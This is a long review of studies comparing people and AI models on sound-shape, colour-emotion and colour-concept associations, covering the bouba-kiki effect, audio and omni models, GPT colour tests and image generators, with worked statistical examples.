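In *Sound to Meaning Mappings in the Bouba-Kiki Effect*, McCormick, Kim and colleagues (2015) combined 15 consonants and seven vowels into 570 two-syllable pseudowords, such as "kupo" and "gubo", to find out which speech sounds matter to the effect. One woman recorded all the words, and 34 English speakers decided whether each sounded rounded or pointed.

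| Sounds in the word | Examples | "Pointed" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voiceless stops | *p, t, k* | 76% |
| Voiced stops | *b, d, g* | 42% |
| Fricatives and affricates | *f, s, v, z* | 56% |
| Sonorants | *m, n, l* | 27% |
| Unrounded vowels | as in "neat" | 62% |
| Rounded vowels | as in "mood" | 38% |

A *b* is only mildly round by this measure, so much of the roundness of "bouba" probably comes from its vowels. Words that mixed round and pointed sounds got intermediate scores, which suggests that listeners judged the whole word.

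Another 31 people rated the words from 1 to 7, some for roundedness and others for pointedness. Changing the vowel type moved the rounded ratings by 1.32 points but the pointed ratings by only 0.47, so the two scales are not exact opposites. Lacey, Jamal and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus Parameters Underlying Sound-Symbolic Mapping of Auditory Pseudowords to Visual Shapes*, report a correlation of −.65 between the two ratings for the words, compared with −.96 for drawn shapes. Tsai and colleagues understate this link when they describe people's two ratings as only weakly related.

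Lacey and colleagues also measured ten acoustic properties of 537 of the recordings. Spectral tilt matched people's judgments most closely. Speech usually has less energy at higher frequencies, and spectral tilt is how steeply the energy falls as the frequency rises. In an invented example, a recording of "mumo" has a level of 60 decibels at 500 Hz and 30 at 4,000 Hz. The frequency doubles three times between these points, so the level falls by 10 decibels per doubling. If "kete" has 54 decibels at 500 Hz and 42 at 4,000 Hz, its level falls by only 4 decibels per doubling. The real recordings differ in the same direction, and "mumo" sounds round while "kete" sounds pointed.

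After spectral tilt (.43), the closest matches in the RSA were changes in the mix of frequencies over time (.25) and the rise and fall of loudness (.14). "Mumo" changes smoothly on both measures, while the consonants of "kete" interrupt the sound.

The properties overlap (a *k* both adds high frequencies and interrupts the voice), so these correlations cannot show which one listeners use. The correlations also come from one speaker's voice and a few dozen students at one American university. In *Acoustic parameter combinations underlying mapping of pseudoword sounds to multiple domains*, Kumar, Lacey and colleagues went on to study combinations of cues. Fort and Schwartz separated two of the cues by replacing speech with half-second bands of noise and independently varying the central frequency and the depth of a brief dip in the middle. Listeners tended to match lower and more continuous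 noises with round shapes, so neither words nor letters are necessary for the effect.

### Models that learned from sights and sounds together

An early study, *Measuring Sound Symbolism in Audio-Visual Models* (Tseng, Shih and colleagues, 2024), tested models that place sounds and pictures in one embedding space. It adapted the embedding probe from *Kiki or Bouba?*, replacing adjectives with pictures and written pseudowords with spoken ones. An image generator made 500 pictures from adjectives such as "plump" and "jagged", and a speech synthesiser spoke 972 pseudowords in four voices. The experimenters scored the sounds on a direction made from the pictures, and vice versa. The table gives the AUC for both, where chance is .50.

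| Model | Training material | Scoring sounds | Scoring pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCLIP | Pictures with spoken captions | .73 | .87 |
| FaST-VGS | Pictures with spoken captions | .71 | .84 |
| ImageBind | Pictures paired with sound, text and other data | .68 | .74 |
| RepLAI | First-person videos of daily activities | .57 | .59 |
| AV-HuBERT | Videos of people talking | .47 | .42 |
| MAViL | Videos with general sounds | .35 | .48 |
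| CAV-MAE | Videos with general sounds | .30 | .31 |

The models trained on spoken captions came closest to the human pattern. SpeechCLIP is weak evidence for an effect of sound, because it builds on CLIP, which scored .70 and .83 on written versions of the same pseudowords. FaST-VGS did not start from CLIP, but it could still have learned the pattern from vocabulary, because its captions are ordinary English sentences read aloud.

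Tseng and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger with speech than with text. SpeechCLIP and CLIP differed by .03 when scoring sounds, and the spoken and written versions of the ImageBind test differed by .09. But BLIP, an image-text model that received only spellings, had the highest score, .84.

CAV-MAE's score of .30 is as far from chance as .70 would be, so the model separates the two kinds of sound, but in the opposite direction from people. The study does not explain why. One possible cause is that the experimenters fed some models a sound with the picture set to zero, or the reverse, which is an unusual input for a model trained on both together.

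If people learn the effect from the noises that round and spiky objects make, models trained on videos of everyday sounds might learn it too. RepLAI shows at most a slight effect, and MAViL and CAV-MAE show none. This is not a fair test, though, because such a model may treat every pseudoword only as speech. Bands of noise like Fort and Schwartz's would be a better test.

### The same words as text and as speech

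Jeong and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger collection of words, LEX-ICON, which contains 2,930 pseudowords of their own and 8,052 mimetic words. Mimetic words, such as "whizz", depict a sound or another sensation. Of these, 826 are English, 809 French, 1,418 Japanese and 4,999 Korean. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni placed the words on up to 25 scales of meaning, such as sharp or round and fast or slow. The models received each word in its usual spelling, as phonetic symbols separated by spaces, and as synthetic speech.

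The results are macro-F1 scores, which guard against a response bias. For one answer, such as "sharp", the F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of sharp words that the model called sharp, FP the number of round words it called sharp, and FN the number of sharp words it called round. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. On the "solid or nonsolid" scale, the answer key has 105 solid pseudowords and 788 nonsolid ones, so a model that always answered "nonsolid" would be right 88% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only .47.

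Averaged over the three forms, the models scored above the .50 baseline on 16 of 19 scales (84.2%) for natural words and 13 of 19 (68.4%) for pseudowords. If each scale had an even chance of exceeding the baseline, 13 or more would do so about 8% of the time. The baseline is fairly strict, because random guessing scores below .50 when one answer is much more common than the other. However, these counts do not measure the size of the effects.

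The scores of the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model on pseudowords are more informative:

| Scale | Spelling | Phonetic symbols | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp or round | .537 | .730 | .580 |
| Big or small | .390 | .640 | .469 |
| Fast or slow | .585 | .621 | .676 |

On shape, the model did much better with phonetic symbols than with speech. It may have been applying what linguists have written about those symbols, a possibility that Kowalczyk's results also left open. Jeong and colleagues argue that speech helps most where the meaning has an acoustic basis, as with size and speed. The speed results fit this claim, but the size results fit it only in that speech scored higher than spelling, as both scores are below .50.

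The best correlation between a model and people was .579. It compares their scores across scales, so it measures whether a model does well on the same scales as people, not whether it gives the same answers for the same words. For example, if people scored .68, .58 and .46 on three scales and a model scored .60, .50 and .38, the correlation would be 1 even though the model did worse on every scale. With 19 scales, the 95% interval around .579 runs from about .17 to .82. The .579 is also the highest of many correlations, one for each combination of model, word type and form of input.

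Four language models produced the answer key for the natural mimetic words by reading their dictionary definitions. Jeong and colleagues kept only the labels on which all four agreed, which removed 67% of them. Requiring agreement makes random mistakes less likely, but the models may share the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both one of the labellers and one of the models tested. A model that knows what "whizz" means can also choose "fast" without using the word's sound.

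To check the key, ten graduate students each listened to 152 words in synthetic speech and answered the same questions. Their macro-F1 scores averaged .58 over the 19 scales, with .68 for "tense or relaxed", .58 for "sharp or round" and .46 for "simple or complex". People can evidently guess some of the labels by ear. But half of the words were pseudowords, whose labels came from published human ratings of speech sounds, so the combined score is a poor test of the language models' labels. People could check those labels directly by reading the definitions and labeling the words themselves.

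Language models contain attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The attention analysis measured how strongly the words "sharp" and "round" in the question drew on each speech sound of the pseudoword. If the attention weight from "sharp" to a *k* is .022 and the weight from "round" is .020, the fraction for "sharp" is .022 / (.022 + .020) = .524. The experimenters repeated each question with the options reversed to cancel the effect of the options' order.

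For pseudowords, the average fraction for the correct option was .523 with phonetic symbols and .506 with speech, and it tended to be higher in the later layers. For natural words, the averages were .507 with phonetic symbols and .501 with speech. With phonetic symbols, "sharp" drew more on *p* and *k*, and "round" more on *m* and *n*, as expected from research on people.

The analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly, which can itself raise the fraction above .50. If chance differences in attention influence the model's answers, those differences will tend to favour the correct option in the questions it got right. Including the wrong answers would show how much of the effect remains, though the effect for speech is very small to begin with.

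### Human recordings and human ratings

Tsai and colleagues used no synthetic speech or model-made labels. They played eight models the "bouba" and "kiki" recordings from the 25-language survey and 536 recordings from McCormick and colleagues' set. Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, Step-Audio2 and GPT-Audio-1.5 took only the two listening tests. The four omni models (Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o-4.5, Gemma4-E4B and Gemini3.5-Flash) also matched sounds to shapes and rated shapes without sound. Each model answered every question 30 times.

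In the first experiment, the models labelled "bouba" and "kiki" as rounded or pointed, but much of their apparent success came from response biases like the one described earlier for MiniCPM-o-4.5. The models' ratings of the 536 pseudowords in the second experiment are a better test. The table shows how these ratings correlate with people's average ratings, along with the RSA correlation with spectral tilt.

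| Rater | Correlation with people | Spectral tilt |
|---|---|---|
| People | .843 (ceiling) | .431 |
| Qwen3-Omni | .470 | .057 |
| Kimi-Audio | .415 | .018 |
| Gemini3.5-Flash | .392 | −.008 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | .283 | .058 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | .231 | .054 |
| Gemma4-E4B | .044 | −.003 |
| Step-Audio2 | −.020 | .026 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −.033 | .002 |

Five of the eight models agreed with people to some extent, and the best reached just over half the human ceiling. The models showed almost no sensitivity to spectral tilt. Across all models and the ten acoustic properties, the strongest link was .104, between Gemini3.5-Flash and the rise and fall of loudness.

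Some of this weakness comes from the low overall agreement. If a model's ratings were people's ratings plus a lot of random noise, its correlations with every cue would shrink together, so their relative sizes are more revealing. For people, spectral tilt is almost twice as strong as the next cue. For Qwen3-Omni, it is slightly weaker than a measure of how clear or hoarse the voice is (.066) and not much stronger than several others. This suggests that the model's ratings are not just people's ratings with added noise.

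It is unclear how Qwen3-Omni reached .470. A speech model can recognise that a recording contains a *k* and then apply what it has learned from text about that letter, without using the energy in the high frequencies. The study did not include written versions of the 536 words. If the model agreed with people as closely on the spellings as on the recordings, its agreement would not be evidence that it uses the sound.

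The four omni models also rated 90 drawn shapes without sound. Their ratings correlated with people's at .94 to .97, close to the ceiling of .99, so the models can tell rounded shapes from pointed ones. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in how the models represent speech.

However, the comparison favours vision. Lacey and colleagues found that people rated nearly all of these shapes as either very rounded or very pointed, but rated many of the pseudowords somewhere in between. A model could therefore get a very high correlation on the shapes by giving every rounded one a 7 and every pointed one a 1, without making finer distinctions. Drawn shapes are also literally pointed, whereas sounds are pointed only figuratively. A closer control would ask the models a literal question about the recordings, such as which of two has more high-pitched energy. If they could answer it,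 they would have access to the cue but not connect it with shape.

### A perfect score on two famous words

The third experiment is the closest to Köhler's task. The omni models received audio of "bouba" or "kiki" and chose between a rounded and a pointed shape, with each shape listed first on half of the trials. The rates are averages over ten prompt languages.

| Rater | "Bouba" with rounded shape | "Kiki" with pointed shape |
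|---|---|---|
| People | .81 | .62 |
| Gemini3.5-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | .67 | .64 |
| Gemma4-E4B | .51 | .50 |
| Qwen3-Omni | .18 | .77 |

Qwen3-Omni mostly chose the pointed shape whatever it heard, even though it had given the most human-like ratings of the pseudowords. MiniCPM-o-4.5 matched the two words to the shapes to some degree, with a d′ of about 0.80, compared with 1.18 for the human averages. Tsai and colleagues count it as a failure too, saying that its preference for the first-listed shape inflated its scores, but with balanced orders such a preference pulls both scores towards .50. The experiment used only one recording of each word and one pair of shapes, so MiniCPM's result may not extend to other stimuli.

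Gemini3.5-Flash scored perfectly on the famous pair, but its ratings of unfamiliar pseudowords were weak, so Tsai and colleagues suspect that it recognised the pair. GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in the written test by Loakman and colleagues. GPT-Audio-1.5, which took only the listening tests, labelled both famous words correctly on every trial in eight of the ten languages, but its ratings of the pseudowords reached only .231.

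Recognition of the words cannot fully explain the result, though. In the labelling task, which had no pictures, Gemini3.5-Flash labelled "kiki" as rounded on every trial with English prompts and on 90% with Italian ones. A model with a learned association between "kiki" and spikiness should have labelled it spiky. Perhaps the pair of shapes made the difference, because the shapes and words together closely resemble the published experiment.

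A model could also score perfectly on one pair without having memorized it. Suppose people's ratings place one word two standard deviations above the average for roundness and another two below it. A model whose ratings correlate with people's at .392 would place them an average of 4 × .392 = 1.57 of its own standard deviations apart. The difference would vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − .392²)) = 1.30. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the model would put about 89% of such pairs in the right order. A model that orders a pair correctly may well do so on every repeat, since the recordings stay the same.

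To test whether Gemini succeeds with "bouba" and "kiki" because it recognizes them, researchers could have it match fifty pairs of new words to the same two shapes, using pairs that people find about as different as the original two. Some of the new words should repeat a syllable, as "kiki" does, because McCormick and colleagues left such words out of their set. If Gemini did much worse on the new pairs, that would support the recognition explanation. If it did nearly as well, its success with the famous pair would need no special explanation.

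The experimenters could also alter the recordings of the well-known test words. Strengthening the high frequencies of "bouba" flattens its spectral tilt but leaves the word easy to recognise. If tilt matters as much as the correlations suggest, people should then find the word less round. A model that relies on recognising the word would give the same answer as before.

### Where in the network the rating forms

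A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a score *s* for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^s(token) / (sum of e^s over all tokens)

If "2" and "6" were the only possible answers and both had a score of 1, each would have a probability of .50. With scores of 1 and 4, the probabilities would be about .05 and .95. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this final step to the numbers from an earlier layer to get the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

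Tsai and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen3-Omni while it rated the 536 recordings and the 90 shapes from 1 to 7. In both tasks, no rating stood out for about the first 90% of the layers, and the model settled on one only in the last four to six. For shapes, the most probable rating was then near 1 for those that people rated low and 6 or 7 for those they rated high. For sounds, the model moved towards 6 or 7 on the "rounded" scale almost regardless of the word, and its ratings on the "pointed" scale separated the words only slightly.

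This result can be consistent with the correlation of .470 because the lens analysis used only the most probable rating at each layer, while the correlation uses ratings averaged over many answers. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of .6 for one word and .8 for another, with the rest going to "6". The most probable rating is 7 for both words, but over many answers the averages would be 6.6 and 6.8. The correlation can detect such small differences, which the lens analysis misses.

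The lens also shows only when an answer becomes readable to the model's final step. Earlier layers could contain information about the sound in another form, or at the positions of the audio tokens, which the analysis did not cover because it looked only at the last token of the prompt. Researchers could test for this information by training a simple model to predict people's ratings from each layer's activations. If the prediction worked in the early layers but not in the late ones, Qwen3-Omni would be losing the information before it answers. If it failed in every layer, the problem would more likely lie in how the model converts sound into tokens.

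## Colour, emotion and concepts

English phrases such as "green with envy" and "feeling blue" directly connect colours with emotions, whereas no everyday phrase connects the letter *k* with spikes. Matches between colours and emotions should therefore be easier to learn from text than the bouba-kiki effect. These matches fit the usual definition of a cross-modal correspondence only loosely, because an emotion is not a sensory feature, but psychologists study them with similar methods.

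### What people agree on

*Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations* (Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,598 people from 30 nations in 22 languages. Participants saw 12 colour words, one at a time, above a wheel of 20 emotions. They could mark any number of emotions, including none, and marked about three per colour on average.

This gives 240 numbers for each nation, each the estimated share of people who link a particular colour with a particular emotion. The researchers correlated each nation's numbers with the average of the other 29. The mean correlation was .88, with a range from .68 for Egypt to .94 for Spain. Correlations between pairs of nations were lower, averaging .78, with a range from .50 for the Netherlands and Azerbaijan to .95 for Switzerland and France.

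These correlations compare averages, and individuals agree much less. Only 14 of the 240 pairs had a worldwide probability of .40 or more, including black with sadness, red with love and yellow with joy. Blue with sadness and green with envy were not among them.

Some links differed by country. Chinese participants connected white with sadness as well as with relief, and Greek participants connected purple with sadness, probably because people in these countries wear those colours in mourning. Nigerians connected red with fear as well as with its usual meanings, and Egyptians did not connect yellow with joy. Climate may also matter. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, people who live nearer the equator are less likely to connect yellow with joy.

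A machine-learning program predicted people's nations from their 240 answers with 34.4% accuracy, compared with 9.7% for always naming the nation with the most participants. Nations with related languages or nearby populations had more similar patterns of answers, but linguistic and geographic distance together explained only 15% of the variation.

Jonauskaite and Mohr (2025), in *Do we feel colours?*, reviewed 132 articles published between 1895 and 2022, with 42,266 participants from 64 countries. For each link between a colour and an emotion, the table shows how many articles reported it, out of those that examined that colour with specific emotion words.

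| Link | Articles reporting it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and joy | 37 of 41 | 90% |
| Black and sadness | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| Red and anger | 38 of 54 | 70% |
| Blue and sadness | 21 of 40 | 53% |
| Blue and calm | 19 of 40 | 48% |
| Green and calm | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| Green and envy | 6 of 35 | 17% |

The shares are percentages of articles, not people, and an article can lower the share for envy just because "envy" wasn't among its answer options. Even so, the table shows that a colour rarely has one meaning. Blue goes with both sadness and calm, and joy goes with eight colours.

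The emotions people associate with a colour depend partly on its shade. People connect light colours with positive emotions, dark ones with negative emotions, and vivid ones with excitement. This makes studies harder to compare, because one study's "blue" may be much darker than another's. Jonauskaite and Mohr also caution that people who link yellow with joy do not necessarily become happier when they look at it. The few experiments on this point are inconclusive.

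### Words, patches and codes

Tests of colour associations in models use three tasks that require different knowledge. The model must link a colour word to an emotion word, a patch of colour to an emotion, or a numerical colour code to a concept.

A model can match "green" to "envy" just by having learned the phrase "green with envy". The match would then reflect a habit of English rather than a link that people share across languages. Jonauskaite and colleagues note that envy can be yellow for Germans and red for Poles. A model that relied on English phrases would therefore do well on a list of English idioms but badly on the worldwide survey, where most of the common links, such as orange with amusement, have no famous phrase.

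A patch of colour contains no words, so the model must connect an image with an emotion. It can still do this by recognising the patch as yellow and then answering as it would for the word "yellow". A test can make this harder by using several shades that share a name, such as pale and dark blue, and checking whether the model's answers differ between them as people's do.

People's colour-emotion associations differ little between colour words and colour patches. In *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings*, participants judged 11 colours either as Arabic words or as patches, and the resulting patterns correlated at .92 or more. In another comparison, *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?*, black was an exception, with stronger negative associations as a word than as a patch. This may be because of expressions such as "blackmail", or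 because the patch did not look fully black.

Colour codes specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Web designers write the three numbers in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters A to F for 10 to 15. An orange with the values 251, 184 and 0 becomes #FBB800, since 251 is 15 × 16 + 11 (FB) and 184 is 11 × 16 + 8 (B8). People rarely link these codes to emotions in writing, for example by calling #FBB800 joyful.

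Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that text can still teach a model about such codes. The source code of web pages contains colour codes next to ordinary sentences, so a page about lemons may include the code for a yellow background. A model can also translate a code into a colour name and then rely on associations between words again.

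Concepts with no visible colour, such as "justice", are more informative about cross-modal correspondences than concepts such as "carrot", which a model may connect with orange only because carrots are orange.

### Seventeen colours and eighty Japanese words

Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, compared the answers of OpenAI's models with those of 12,369 people surveyed in Japan, a country missing from the 30-nation survey. For each question, participants saw one colour and chose one of ten words from a single category, such as taste, emotion, landscape or rhythm. With 17 colours and eight categories, there were 136 questions, which the researchers divided among three groups.

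The models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, answered the same questions in Japanese. Most received the colours as red, green and blue values. One version of GPT-4 received images, and GPT-4o was tested both ways. Each question was asked 100 times with the options in random order, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the word most people had chosen. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

GPT-4o's median score was about 50% with images and 40% with colour values. The earlier GPT-4 models reached about 20%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 were close to chance. The advantage of images is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap widely (16% to 70% with images, 20.5% to 51.5% with values). GPT-4o did better on cream with images, and better on navy, dark green and violet with values.

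People's own answers varied a lot, so a perfect score is the wrong comparison for a score of 50%. The median entropy of their answers was about 1.9 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of ln 10 = 2.30 for ten words. At an entropy of 1.9, the most popular word can have at most about 45% of the votes. A single participant, scored by the same rule as the models, would therefore agree with the most popular choice less than half the time on a typical question. GPT-4o seems to match the most popular answers about as well as one person does, but to be a much poorer substitute for the whole population.

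The results for taste and emotion differed sharply. With images, GPT-4o had a median above 70% for taste. It matched red with "spicy" and yellow with "sour", as people did, possibly because chillies are red and lemons are yellow. It did less well on emotions, where associations with objects help less. People most often chose "sad" for blue, but none of the models did, even though "feeling blue" is a common English phrase. The models more often chose words for calm or excitement. Their knowledge of the English idiom evidently did not carry over to Japanese questions about a colour value or an image.

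Fukushima and colleagues also used a form of RSA, based on how much the answers for each pair of colours differed across all 80 words. These differences correlated with people's at around .7 for the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 models and .32 for GPT-3. So a model can treat roughly the same colours as alike as people do, but still attach the wrong words to them.

### The right colour with too much certainty

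The models' answers varied much less than people's, and the newer models generally varied less than GPT-3. An invented example shows why the top answer alone can hide this. Suppose people and a model choose one of five colours for the concept "joy":

| Colour | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | .40 | .90 |
| Orange | .25 | .05 |
| Pink | .20 | .03 |
| Blue | .10 | .01 |
| Grey | .05 | .01 |

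The model ranks the colours in the same order as people do, and the correlation between the two columns is .84. But it gives yellow a probability of 90%, while only 40% of people choose it. Matching people's distribution would require moving half of the total probability from yellow to the other colours.

The entropy of the colour choices is 1.42 nats for the people and 0.44 for the model. People's choices therefore vary as much as if they picked evenly among about four colours (e^1.42 ≈ 4.1), and the model's as if it picked evenly among one or two (e^0.44 ≈ 1.6). A designer looking for colours that could suggest joy would learn little from the model beyond yellow.

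The evidence for such over-certainty in the Japanese study is weaker than the low entropies suggest, because of a setting called temperature. The temperature T determines how strongly the likeliest answers dominate when a language model picks one:

new probability of an answer = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all answers)

A temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 gives nearly all the probability to the most likely answer. Fukushima and colleagues used a temperature of 0 throughout. At that setting, even a model with exactly the human probabilities in the table would answer "yellow" 100 times out of 100, with an entropy of 0.

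The remaining variation came from shuffling the options. It mainly reflects how easily a new order changes the top answer, though Fukushima and colleagues treat it as a sign of how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities. GPT-3's high entropy may therefore come from order effects rather than human-like variety. A proper comparison would use the probabilities directly or sample many answers at temperature 1.

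A higher temperature can correct some overconfidence. At a temperature of 3, the invented model's probability for yellow falls from .90 to about .47, and orange rises to .18. But the same setting would also flatten the answers for "lemon", where people do agree. A single temperature cannot match the spread of people's answers for every concept.

Other studies have found similarly uniform answers. Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Comparing AI and Human Emotional Responses to Color*, compared AI and human ratings of colours on scales between opposite adjectives, such as warm–cool and heavy–light, and matches between colours and words. The AI came close to people on those two scales and was often more consistent. It did worse on modern–classical and active–passive, and on linking colours with joy and anticipation.

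Common expressions may explain some of this. English speakers routinely call red a warm colour, and "light" can mean both pale and not heavy, so text contains direct clues about those two scales. No equally familiar expression describes a colour as classical.

Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a comparison in which GPT's colour associations were highly consistent but differed from people's, so consistency does not indicate accuracy. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emotion. GPT-4o's ratings of words and images often correlated with people's at .9 or more, but language models' ratings were much more uniform than people's.

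### Seventy-one colours and seventy concepts

Mukherjee and colleagues avoided the problem of a single top answer by measuring how strongly people connect a concept with each of 71 colours, spread across the range that people can see. The 70 concepts ranged from "banana" and "shirt" to "justice" and "beside". The human data came from 720 American psychology students, who each used a slider to rate every colour for five concepts, from "not at all" to "very much".

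GPT-4 received a colour code and a concept and gave a rating between 0 and 1. For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's 71 ratings with people's average ratings. The table shows the mean correlation across concepts.

| Way of asking | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Code, one rating | .71 |
| Code, with the full list of colours first | .70 |
| Code, average of ten ratings at temperature 1 | .73 |
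| Colour patch instead of code (GPT-4V) | .76 |
| Two halves of the human participants, corrected | .93 |

Averaging ten ratings helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off after about five. Random variation therefore accounts for little of the gap between GPT-4 and people. Colour patches were not reliably better than colour codes. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rated every colour 0 for "beside", so the researchers had to leave that concept out of its average.

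With single ratings of colour codes, the correlations for individual concepts ranged from .08 to .93. They were higher for concepts with high specificity, meaning that a few colours stand out rather than all the colours getting similar ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated specificity from the entropy of people's ratings. "Carrot" has much higher specificity than "bird", though both are concrete, and "love" has higher specificity than "leisure", though both are abstract. Abstractness also predicted lower correlations, but only because abstract concepts tend to have less distinctive colours. When the analysis included both properties, only specificity predicted how well GPT-4 did.

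Part of this result may come from the correlation itself. Suppose GPT-4 makes random errors with a standard deviation of .10 for every concept. If people's ratings for "carrot" vary between colours with a standard deviation of .30, the expected correlation is:

r = .30 / √(.30² + .10²) = .95

If their ratings for "leisure" vary by only .07, the same errors give:

r = .07 / √(.07² + .10²) = .57

GPT-4 would be equally accurate for both concepts but would seem to fail on "leisure". The size of its errors for each concept would show whether it is really less accurate for concepts with low specificity. People also agreed less about such concepts, so their averages are a less reliable standard.

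Mukherjee and colleagues take GPT-4's success as evidence that web data contain enough structure to teach associations between colours and concepts, without any training designed for the purpose. This seems right, but the results with colour codes do not show that text is enough, because it is unclear whether GPT-4 learned from text alone. The paper describes GPT-4 as multimodal in one place and language-only in another, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its training.

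In a further experiment, people had to work out what the colours in a chart stood for. They could do this when the colours were chosen using GPT-4's ratings of colour-concept associations, and in some cases they did better than with colours chosen using human ratings. GPT-4's ratings only need to identify colours that distinguish the concepts in the chart, so they don't have to match people's ratings exactly.

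### Reading colours from generated pictures

Researchers can also measure colour associations by prompting an image generator with a concept and counting the colours in its pictures. *GenColor* (2025) uses this method to find typical colours for designers, because web photographs of the same thing vary so much in lighting and style.

*Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* (2025) applies the method to emotions. The study generated pictures of several subjects with different emotions and measured the lightness, colour and chroma (vividness) of each picture. Vivid red was associated with both joy and rage. This agrees with research on humans, in which red is exciting but can be positive or negative.

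However, a picture of rage may be red because it shows a flushed face or a fire, so the method cannot easily separate the colour of an emotion from the colours of things that go with it. Image generators are also trained on pictures in which artists and photographers used colour to create a mood. Their output is good evidence of what such pictures look like, but it does not show that the generators connect colour and emotion in any other way.

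*ColorConceptBench* (Ruan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared generated pictures with human colouring. In the human part of the study, 168 designers coloured simple sketches of 1,281 concepts. About five designers worked on each concept, producing 6,369 coloured sketches in total. The concepts included plain objects, objects in a particular state (such as "polluted" water) and places with a mood (such as "lonely"). Seven open image generators then made pictures of the same concepts. A program isolated the object in each picture and sorted its colours into the 71 colours that Mukherjee and colleagues used.

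The table gives averages over the seven generators for pictures in a natural style. The hue error is the angle on the colour circle between the designers' main colour and the generator's. The maximum is 180°, and random hues would differ by 90° on average.

| Concepts | Correlation with designers | Same top colour | Hue error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objects | .67 | 14% | 36° |
| Objects in a particular state | .66 | 13% | 42° |
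| Places with a mood | .64 | 12% | 54° |

The top colours rarely matched, although the distributions were moderately similar. In the invented example, by contrast, only the top colour was right. With 71 categories, two neighbouring shades of brown count as different colours, so the hue error is a fairer measure of the top colour than the percentage of exact matches.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that image generators are insensitive to abstract meanings. The hue errors support this, but the correlations hardly change between plain objects and places with a mood. This may be partly because a lonely cabin is still mostly the colour of a cabin, so knowledge of objects can keep the correlation high even if the word "lonely" has no effect on the image. Comparing only the change in colour between "cabin" and "lonely cabin" would isolate the effect of the mood.

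Larger image generators did not do better. Qwen-Image (20 billion parameters) had no clear advantage over Stable Diffusion 3 (2 billion), and SANA-1.5 (4.8 billion) was among the best on most measures. The generators differ in design and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Making the pictures follow the prompt more strictly did not close the gap either.

These results don't show whether image generators are over-certain about colour. The entropy of their colours differed from that of the designers' colours by about 0.5 to 0.7 on average, but this measure doesn't include the direction of the difference, so a generator whose colours were too uniform could get the same score as one whose colours were too varied. With only five designers per concept, the estimate of how much people differ is also rough.

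Wang and Park (2026), in *Word-color association from large-scale online data*, propose collecting associations from web images instead, partly because the data and methods behind language models are opaque. Other researchers can then inspect the pictures that produced an association. The approach could also help explain the models' answers by showing which associations are common in pictures people publish.

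### Beyond English and Japanese

Most of this evidence concerns prompts in English or Japanese and GPT models from May 2024 or earlier. *Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming* reports that systematic multilingual tests are lacking even for naming colours, a simpler task than linking them with emotions. Some colour names are hard to translate, such as "periwinkle" into a language with no word for the flower. Language models are also less reliable in languages with little written material.

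The 30-nation survey could be used to test models in 22 languages, but a high correlation with a nation's answers would not by itself show that a model had learned anything about that nation. A model that gave the worldwide average in every language would already correlate with each nation's answers at .88 on average. Researchers could subtract the worldwide pattern first and check whether the model predicts the remaining differences between nations.

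The local exceptions would be especially useful to test. Researchers could ask a model about purple in Greek, white in Chinese and yellow in Egyptian Arabic, then ask the same questions in English for comparison. If the model linked purple more strongly with sadness only in Greek, it would have learned an association specific to Greek texts. If it also did so when an English prompt merely mentioned Greece, it might instead be applying a stored fact about Greek mourning clothes.

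## Texture, taste and mood

Researchers find touch harder to study than colour, in both people and models, because textures such as "soft" or "rough" have no equivalent of the six-character code that specifies a colour exactly. In people, the clearest findings link textures to valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is).

### How people respond to textures

People generally find smooth surfaces pleasant. *Material Dependency of Crossmodal Correspondences in Shitsukan (with a Focus on Food)* (Nakatani and Spence, 2026) reviews two studies in which Etzi and colleagues moved common materials, including sandpaper, across participants' skin. Participants rated the smoother materials as more pleasant and, in the second study, more comforting.

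*Rough Meanings* (2026), a University of Bristol study, used 3D-printed textures that varied systematically in roundness and size. This avoided a problem with materials such as silk and sandpaper, which have familiar names and differ in many ways besides roughness. Thirty people explored the printed textures by touch, with and without seeing them. They often linked rounded textures with "bouba" and pleasantness, and pointed ones with "kiki", higher arousal and warmer colours.

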